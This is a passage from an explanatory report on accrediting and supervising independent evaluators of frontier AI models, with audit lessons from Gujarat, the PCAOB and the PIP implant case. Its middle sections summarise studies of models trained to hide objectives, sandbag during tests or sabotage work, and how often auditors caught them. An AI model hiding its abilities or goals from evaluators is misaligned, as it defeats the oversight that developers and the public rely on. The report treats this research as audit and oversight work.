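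Thompson (2006), in a protocol for chemistry laboratories, recommends that the organiser set the standard deviation in the formula according to how much error the users of a result can tolerate. It usually isn't calculated from the spread of the participants' results. A relative uncertainty of 10% may be fine for an environmental measurement but far too high for pricing scrap that contains gold. If an evaluator's errors match the tolerance, about 95% of its scores will fall between −2 and 2. A single warning is therefore no great concern, but a score beyond ±3 should occur only about three times in a thousand.

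In an invented example, the assigned success rate on the hacking exercises is 62%, and the standard deviation for the test is 5 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Reported success rate | Calculation | z | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | (60 − 62) / 5 | −0.4 | Acceptable |
| B | 66% | (66 − 62) / 5 | 0.8 | Acceptable |
| C | 45% | (45 − 62) / 5 | −3.4 | Calls for action |

Evaluator C probably under-elicited the model, meaning it failed to bring out an ability the model had, since A and B got the same frozen model to complete far more of the same exercises. C may have used a poor harness or set too small a budget for each attempt. Alternatively, C's scoring software might have rejected real break-ins. The organiser can check this by rescoring C's logs. If the result stays at 45%, the model did fail the remaining exercises when C tested it.

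The effect of luck on the score has to be small compared with the tolerance. With a single attempt at each of 50 exercises, the 4-point standard error worked out earlier would be nearly as large as a 5-point tolerance, so the organiser should ask for repeated attempts. The tolerance should depend on the decision the result will inform. Five points is too loose if a developer has promised stricter safeguards at a success rate of 65% and the model is at 62%.

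#### When everyone under-elicits

The calculation depends on the assigned value. In chemistry, organisers most often take it from the participants' own results, using a median or a similar average that outliers barely affect. According to Thompson, long experience shows that these values are usually very close to reliable reference values. But he warns that if most participants share a bias, the few who are right may receive extreme scores.

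Suppose five evaluators test the frozen model. Four use the same weak harness and report 43%, 44%, 45% and 46%, while the fifth has built a better harness and reports 62%. The median is 45%. The four weak results get scores between −0.4 and 0.2, and the fifth gets 3.4, so the organiser asks the fifth evaluator to explain its error, even though its result is the best of the five. If the fifth had used the weak harness too, all five would have passed and no one would have learned that the model could do better.

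Thompson considers an undetected shared bias rare except in small populations that use the same method. Frontier evaluation is exposed to this problem because it is a small field whose members often share software. Thompson also considers the average too uncertain with fewer than about 15 participants, and 15 organisations able to run frontier cyberattack tests would be hard to find.

An organiser could also set the assigned value by asking a few expert teams to spend far more time and computing power on the item than participants will have, and then using the highest success rate that a second team can reproduce. The extra effort is essential because, as Thompson notes, reference laboratories that follow a routine procedure tend to do no better than the participants. Even this value is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so a high score needs different treatment from a low one. If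 an evaluator reports 80% on the item in the example, its z is 3.6, which normally calls for action. The organiser should look for leaked solutions and lenient scoring. If the break-ins are genuine, it should raise the assigned value and give the evaluator credit.

### Models with planted flaws

Chemists can also create a known answer by adding a measured amount of a substance to a clean sample. The AI equivalent, often called a model organism, is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a particular way. An investigator then tries to find the planted flaw without knowing what it is. This test suits flaws that have no natural success rate to measure, such as a hidden goal.

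In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind exercise using a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the model's internal features helped teams identify the objective. The teams did this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

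The exercise showed that people not involved in the training could find a concealed objective, but it gives only a very rough idea of how often they would. If the four teams were a random sample of similar teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) explains that more human trials would be difficult because people cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and because it is nearly impossible to find enough expert auditors for a statistically meaningful result.

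AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic set them the same problem. A single agent solved it in only 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to solving it. A proficiency test that gave only some participants such tools would measure access as well as skill. These rates may not hold for other problems, since Anthropic had developed the agent on the same exercise. Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

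#### Sandbagging and sabotage

In a harder exercise, the UK AI Security Institute gave its evaluators five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits intended to arouse suspicion. After up to 160 person-hours, the evaluators had classified one of the five models correctly. They rated all three harmless models more than 90% likely to be hiding ability, and they recommended only one model for deployment, which was in fact hiding ability. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

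This happened at one of the best-resourced evaluators in the world, so general incompetence is an unlikely explanation. The methods were not good enough, and the team ran out of time for some checks that later analysis suggested would have helped. If no evaluator can reliably detect hidden ability, an accreditation body should not include "detects hidden ability" in any evaluator's scope, whatever the evaluator's qualifications. A narrower entry for removing this kind of underperformance might be justified. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both deceptive models, which suggests that evaluators may be able to remove the underperformance before they can detect it.

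A later Anthropic exercise went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher and an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the contrast with the Institute's result doesn't show that Anthropic's auditor was more skilled. Scores are comparable only between evaluators who examined the same models with the same time and tools.

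On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly. But its overall report for the other two models omitted that evidence, and their average scores did not stand out from those of the harmless models. The researcher caught them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The agent was good at elicitation, and the researcher supplied the assurance skill of deciding which evidence to read.

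#### How to score the exercise

Under AuditBench's scoring rule, the investigator may offer ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but an evaluator that reported ten hidden behaviours to a developer, nine of them false, would not be much use. The Institute's rules are a better model for accreditation. To win, its evaluators had to put the probability of hidden ability at 90% or more for every deceptive model and at 50% or less for every harmless one. They also had to present evidence that a referee could follow.

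Five models are too few for a pass mark, because an evaluator that tossed a coin would get at least four right 19% of the time. With ten models and a pass mark of nine, coin-tossing would succeed only about 1% of the time. At the pace of the Institute's first phase, ten models would take 320 person-hours, or eight weeks of one person's work. An accreditation body could spread the models over several rounds and retire each one after use, since participants will discuss them.

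### Does finding planted flaws predict finding natural ones?

Thompson warns chemists that a substance added to a sample may bind to it more loosely than one that was there naturally, and so be unrealistically easy to recover. Flaws planted in AI models can likewise be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the originals. Even when the models processed random web text, the differences revealed the subject of the extra training. A model trained on false facts about cakes, for example, produced traces related to baking. An AI investigator that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

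An evaluator could therefore do very well by learning to spot recent narrow training. That skill would help little with a frontier model whose flaw emerged gradually during ordinary training, especially without a clean original for comparison.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily the quirk can be found. They trained small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then applied several tools for reading a model's internal activity. One tool, an AI model that describes another model's activity in words, led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. For models with the quirk mixed into a normal stage of training,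 which is more realistic, the average was 10.8%. The ranking of the training methods also changed between quirks and between the two base models. The same investigator could therefore do very well or very badly depending on which version the organiser picked. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models.

AuditBench supports the same conclusion with much larger models and more worrying behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of training and 22.2% on the hardest.

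Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models whose training had damaged their general abilities. One group had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying a car and could no longer give reasons, so an investigator could learn nothing by asking for them. Across 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues made, a common tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. An accreditation body can't correct for artificial flaws by taking a fixed amount off everyone's score, because planting may make a flaw either easier or harder to find.

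Some evidence suggests that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. The Anthropic agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unplanned ones in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. But no one knows how many natural flaws that model had, so we can't tell what share the agent found.

A poor result on planted flaws is therefore more informative than a good one. An evaluator that misses overt sabotage despite adequate time and access should not be accredited to find concealed sabotage. One that finds every planted flaw has shown that it can investigate methodically and weigh evidence, but it may still miss a flaw that arose naturally. Organisers can make a good result more informative by planting each flaw in several ways and including harmless models. When someone discovers a serious natural flaw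 in a released model, the accreditation body can also check who had tested that version and whether their reports mentioned the flaw.

### What a competence file should contain

An accreditation body could collect all this evidence in a competence file for each domain in an evaluator's scope. The file should start with a list of the people who have demonstrated each of the three skills, including how they did so and which of them are subcontractors. If only one person on the hacking team can build a harness, the accreditation body should know, because the team would no longer be competent if that person left.

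An evaluator's record of past work should list the model version, the hours spent, the access the evaluator had and the question it was trying to answer. Without these details, a long client list is little evidence of competence. The accreditation body should also ask for the complete logs of a few projects that it chooses itself.

Known misses are the entry evaluators will most want to leave out. A miss is a flaw that someone else found in a model after the evaluator had tested it for that kind of flaw. The evaluator should explain whether it lacked access, time or skill, and what it has changed since. The accreditation body should add misses from public reports, since an evaluator has little reason to look for its own. The body should not penalise every miss, or evaluators will avoid difficult work and write reports too vague to be wrong. Repeating the same miss is a better reason to narrow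 the scope of an evaluator's accreditation.

Test results should include every round the evaluator entered, with failures, false alarms and the sign of each z-score. An evaluator whose scores are always between −1 and −2 passes every round but is probably under-eliciting every time. The results should also name the harness and any AI agent the evaluator used, because another agent may perform quite differently. CREST's scheme already examines a security firm's tools along with its expertise.

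Each skill needs its own renewal date. Knowledge of how to sample records goes out of date slowly, so a review every two or three years may be enough. For elicitation, evaluators should probably take a new proficiency test every six months, on a recent model. The accreditation body should bring the date forward if key staff leave or the evaluator replaces its main harness. If the date passes without a new test, that skill should automatically drop out of the evaluator's scope of accreditation.

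## Who chooses, pays and inspects the evaluator

An evaluator can pass every proficiency test and still slant a report to please its client. Suppose the hacking team finds that a model helps attackers far more than its developer expected. That developer may also decide who evaluates its next model, what the job pays and how much of the report the public sees. Accreditation criteria can restrict this pressure, but someone has to keep checking that evaluators comply.

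### Seven kinds of pressure and a rule for each

| What the developer controls | Rule for the accreditation criteria | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An outside body assigns the evaluator from a list of qualified ones | The evaluator may not know the developer's systems |
| Fees | The fee is fixed in advance, and no client provides more than a set share of income | Specialists with few possible clients may break the limit |
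| Repeat business | The evaluator serves one fixed term of several years, then leaves | Its successor has to learn everything again |
| Consulting work | The evaluator sells the developer nothing else, and recent advisers stay off the team | Large firms may prefer the consulting |
| Access | Both sides agree access in writing before work starts, and the report lists every refusal | Negotiations take longer and may fail |
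| Publication | The developer may correct errors and redact secrets, but the evaluator decides the conclusions | Developers may share less |
| Jobs and shares | Staff wait before moving in either direction, and lead evaluators own no shares in the developer | The rule excludes some of the few hundred specialists |

These rules bind only the evaluator. A developer that dislikes them can hire an unaccredited firm, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires accreditation.

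Rules from larger markets are hard to copy, including the limit on fees from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get almost 17% of its fees from each company and break both limits. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit. Evaluators could also take other clients, but that would divert scarce specialists to less important work.

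A firm can earn far more from consulting than from auditing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from consulting for it. Desai warns that an AI evaluator might have helped design the safeguards it is judging. An accreditation body would need to examine the partnership between Anthropic and Accenture closely, asking how much of the planned investment goes to evaluation and what else each partner gains.

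Shares in AI developers are a particular problem because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. Former employees often cannot sell their shares quickly because many of these companies are still private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. That person might do all the substantive work while a respectable lead auditor's name is on the audit, which is one reason to make the lead auditor sign the findings. The criteria should also cover relatives. A written rule would have settled whether METR's investigator had a conflict when their spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

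Funding rules don't stop evaluators from depending on developers for access. METR takes no funding from frontier labs, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften a finding to avoid losing access to future models. They recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. Refusing would then count against the developer, though the developer could still choose a different auditor next time.

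### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such rules work comes from a two-year field experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported on it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator certified each four-person audit team and recertified it every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, and a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

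Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

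- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the plants themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

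The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings. They then averaged the scores for water and air. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

| Result | Old system | New system |
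|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of airborne particles in 7% of cases, but the colleges found them in 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors.

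About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few very dirty plants raise the comparison group's average, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

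The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people repeating the readings began to collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

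#### What this says about the case for accreditation

Audit-firm executives who call for accreditation, such as Desai, sell accredited services. Evidence from Gujarat nonetheless supports the main argument made by the auditor in Federal News Network, that careless firms undercut careful ones. When audit reports there sold for less than it cost to take the measurements behind them, an honest auditor could compete only by losing money.

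Gujarat also shows that accreditation alone is not enough. The auditors who filed the false reports were certified, and their certificates lasted only two years. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. These requests are sensible, but none would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator.

### What carries over to a small market

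Random assignment was easy in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. A developer that needs a cyberattack evaluation may have only four or five qualified evaluators to choose from, some with conflicts of interest. An outside body could still choose the evaluator, even if the developer could guess the result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. This is true of frontier AI, so a single term of about three years would be reasonable.

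Repeat checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each job has a one-in-five chance of a check, an audit team with 15 jobs a year has a 96% chance of being checked at least once. An evaluator with three jobs a year has only a 49% chance, and raising it to 96% would mean checking about two-thirds of its jobs. Repeating a small random part of every job, such as five of the 50 hacking exercises, would be cheaper.

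The results of those checks would be harder to interpret. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, but a second AI evaluator might share the first one's weak harness and reproduce a result that is too low. Paying a bonus for agreement could discourage an evaluator from building a better harness. Tying bonuses to proficiency tests and planted flaws would be safer, because the organiser has better evidence of the right answer in those cases. The checker should also not compete with the evaluator, so government institutes such as the UK's AISI are the obvious candidates.

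Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors guard their reputations more carefully when there are few of them, but add that US experience shows this is not enough without regulation. In frontier AI, evaluators also have few clients. An evaluator that offends one of six developers risks losing a sixth of its market, and a reputation for honesty helps it only if the other five want honest reports.

Gujarat's regulator also gave plants a reason to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. The White House accord is voluntary, so a more accurate report might embarrass a developer without making it change anything.

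### Who should pay

Developers and philanthropists fund most AI evaluators today, and some governments run their own institutes. Evaluators face some pressure whoever funds them.

| Who pays | Can the developer under review cut off the money? | Who else could apply pressure? | How steady is the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Its investors | Lasts while developers want reports |
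| A pooled fund | Only by leaving the fund | Developers acting together | Steady only if contributions are compulsory |
| Government | No, though it can lobby | Ministers and legislators | Depends on each budget |
| Philanthropy | No | Donors, some of whom may own AI shares | Hard to predict |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels, similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors. Six contributors in that range would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year. For comparison, the UK's AISI has £66 million.

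An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an evaluator and which methods to accept, and would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between developers after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The developers could then influence the fund's rules before it hired anyone, and any of them could threaten to stop contributing. The formula would also let a developer that rents its computing power pay less than one that builds data centres, because it has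 less capital spending, even if its models were just as dangerous. A levy on total spending on AI development would be fairer, though harder to check.

A fund also cannot make a developer give evaluators access to its models. Unless contributors promise access to whichever evaluator the fund appoints, it could pay for an excellent team that sees only the public version of a model.

Government funding would avoid the problem of voluntary contributions, and institutes such as AISI can handle classified information. But a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed, or is one of their customers, may not welcome unfavorable findings. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support a whole field.

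Insurers could also pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. This arrangement suits ordinary business losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records. It works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer has no past losses to base a price on and could not cover the worst ones.

Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any one model, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Instead, six companies are due to hire their own auditors by then. A compulsory levy, with an independent body assigning the evaluators, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. Until a government creates such a levy, the six companies could at least agree to fixed fees and multi-year terms, so that an evaluator could not lose its next contract over an unfavourable report.

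### Supervision after accreditation

An evaluator can change a lot after its first assessment, so accreditation bodies return for surveillance visits to check a sample of recent work and ask about new staff, methods and clients. ISO/IEC 17011 allows up to two years between on-site assessments. For frontier evaluators, a visit every six months would match how quickly their elicitation skills go out of date.

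Surveillance visits can show whether an evaluator followed its procedures, but may not show whether its conclusions were right. A second team can check the conclusions by repeating past work with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as one way for a supervisor to inspect AI auditors. The team would need the same model version, so developers would have to keep old versions available.

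Complaints can reveal things an inspector would not think to look for, such as an employee's account of a manager rewriting a finding. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends clear procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, investigations of alleged violations, and disciplinary measures up to removal from the register. It also suggests a standard contract term that lets the overseer see client information. Without that term, an evaluator could answer any complaint by saying its confidentiality agreement prevents it from showing the evidence.

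The penalty should depend on what the evaluator did wrong. If its methods for one test have become outdated, the accreditation body can remove that test from its scope until it passes a new proficiency test. If it hid a consulting contract, the body should suspend the whole accreditation, because the concealment casts doubt on every report. An evaluator that invents results should lose its accreditation permanently. The body should publish each decision and say which earlier reports readers can still rely on. Gujarat's rules allowed the regulator to void all of a dishonest auditor's reports. Doing the same to an AI evaluator would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong, so they should get time to find a replacement evaluator.

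In a field this small, the supervisor may be reluctant to remove an evaluator. If only four evaluators can test for cyberattacks, removing one cuts that capacity by a quarter. Training new evaluators therefore also makes sanctions more credible.

#### What the US audit regulator finds

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest US audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits and record a serious deficiency if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

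The PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of the public-company audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025. Since inspectors often pick audits that look risky, these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. Even so, they show that qualified auditors working under detailed standards often fall short, and that inspectors can detect this by reading the auditors' files.

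Recent results for the four largest firms are harder to interpret. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* put their combined deficiency rate at 12% in 2020, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. The rate fell to 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). Deloitte and Ernst & Young were at 5%, PricewaterhouseCoopers at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

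The fall may mean that the big firms improved, or that the regulator became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) leans towards the second explanation. It puts the probability that chance explains the fall from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% or 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The final reports on the four firms were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before. One possible explanation is that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, but the post acknowledges that this is speculation.

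A deficiency rate depends on both the auditor and the inspector, so the public evidence cannot show which of them caused a change. A supervisor of AI evaluators could help separate the two effects by having its inspectors re-inspect a few old files every year without seeing the earlier findings. If the same files start to receive fewer findings, the inspectors have become more lenient.

#### What the certifier of PIP implants missed

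Koivula and Tlaie present Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜVs) as a model for AI. The tradition began when local business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. A company from this tradition was also involved in the best-known failure of a European certifier.

TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The gel went into implants for 300,000 women, according to *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* in Lincoln Daily News. PIP's staff knew when the annual inspections were coming and removed the evidence beforehand.

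PIP's purchasing records still contained evidence of the fraud, according to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department without noticing the gap. The court held that the gap should have led to an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. Asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed the substitution.

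TÜV Rheinland maintains that it could not have detected the fraud. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* points out that French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP. It also cites a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine business records. But the ruling also required certifiers to act on signs that a device might not meet the rules, and 20,000 implants without any approved gel were a clear sign.

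An AI evaluator should similarly compare records that the developer keeps for different purposes. If a developer says that it reviews every alert about cyber misuse, the evaluator can compare the number of alerts with the hours that reviewers worked. The evaluator could also make unannounced checks, such as querying the public model from ordinary accounts to see whether it behaves like the version the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint".

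### Liability

Lawsuits can punish an evaluator when its supervisor does nothing, but the PIP breast implant cases show how slow and unpredictable they are. In 2023, a French appeal court ordered the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In a larger French case that year, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of negligence but sent damages back to a lower court. The lower court had held the certifier responsible for implants from 2001 onwards, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the gap in the records could not have been found before 2004. Two more French decisions in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). According to a company press release carried by EuropaWire (2023), German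 courts rejected every claim, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

The larger French case involved more than 8,500 parties. If 8,500 people each received the average amount from the smaller case, the total would be about €140 million, far more than an evaluator with a few dozen staff could pay. Brundage and colleagues worry that such risks would lead evaluators to refuse the most dangerous models, where independent testing matters most. A developer might also sue an evaluator over a bad report that hurt the developer's share price.

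They therefore propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect evaluators that act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Although some of them work for evaluators, the proposal is reasonable if the protection is narrow. It should cover an evaluator that used sound methods and missed a well-hidden flaw, but not one that ignored a discrepancy as obvious as PIP's. The developer should remain liable for the harm in either case, so that victims still have someone to sue.

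### Who supervises the supervisor

An AI audit standards board would write the rules for evaluators and revise them as methods change. An "auditor of auditors" would also inspect and discipline evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would do both, as the PCAOB does for financial audits. Because the non-profit would be private, it could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff. Its standards would set lasting goals, such as drawing out a model's strongest performance, and leave the methods flexible.

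When one body both writes the rules and enforces them, inspectors who keep finding the same mistake can have the rule behind it rewritten within weeks. But anyone who gains control of that body controls both the rules and their enforcement.

AI companies could gain that control through the experts they supply, who may want to return to the industry. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give people from outside both industries a large share of the board's seats. These outsiders would help with decisions about sanctions and conflicts of interest. But they would still depend on staff with industry ties for technical questions, so the staff need cooling-off periods as well.

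Governments can capture a supervisor too. The PCAOB's recent history shows how quickly an administration can change a supervisor's leadership and budget, whether or not this affected the 2025 inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing funding from varied sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members, but the United States may be unwilling to let foreign governments help decide who can audit its leading AI companies. Accreditation bodies already use a more modest arrangement, sending assessors to examine one another before recognising each other's accreditations. National AI supervisors could do the same and publish their disagreements.

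The risk of capture is a better reason to make a supervisor's work public than to have no supervisor, because without one developers would face even less resistance when they pressured evaluators. Outsiders could question the PCAOB's 2025 results only because the law requires it to publish a report on every inspection, but they could not resolve their doubts because the law also keeps draft findings confidential. A supervisor of AI evaluators could publish how many draft findings it withdrew for each evaluator and why, removing only the details that would expose a developer's secrets.

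## What evaluators must be allowed to see, and how they must protect it

Even a competent, independent and well-supervised evaluator can learn very little about a model, because the developer decides how much access it gets. Suppose the hacking team passed its proficiency tests on a frozen open-weight model, which it could retrain and whose internals it could examine. A developer then gives the team an ordinary customer's login to a new model. The model refuses most of the exercises, and the team cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to do them or its safeguards are hiding that ability. The team's accreditation is valid, but it covers methods that the team cannot use with a customer's access.

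Brief retraining restored hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, but an evaluator accredited for that technique could use it only if the developer allowed the evaluator to train the model. Each entry in a scope of accreditation should therefore name the access that the method needs, and an evaluator that got less access should not cite its accreditation for the result.

### Model, information and time

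*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. The paper is based on public documents, so it may have missed private arrangements.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read the answers but cannot look inside it. Such access can still go well beyond what customers get. The developer may provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and let the evaluator switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. It may also show the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. This can help the evaluator tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do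 it.

Grey-box access adds fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own data), a limited view of the model's internal workings, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks 20 times will estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Log-probabilities can show the 30% after one query. They remove the chance variation between attempts but not the variation between questions, and they help little with a hacking exercise that takes hundreds of steps.

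With white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and train the model towards any objective. The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the model, because the developer can offer these tools through an interface on the developer's servers.

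The information developers give evaluators varies just as much. A developer might only list the topics it excluded from the training data, or it might let the evaluator search the data. It might share only an assurance about its own test results, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal findings. An evaluator cannot check an assurance like that, but with full transcripts of the tests it could find a software bug that had lowered the model's score.

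Time limits how much an evaluator can do with the access it has. In three weeks or less, evaluators mostly reuse existing tests and have little chance to repeat the ones that fail. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time cannot make up for missing access, because some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from a model's answers alone.

### Three access levels

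Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels and match each one to a phrase in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Matching phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
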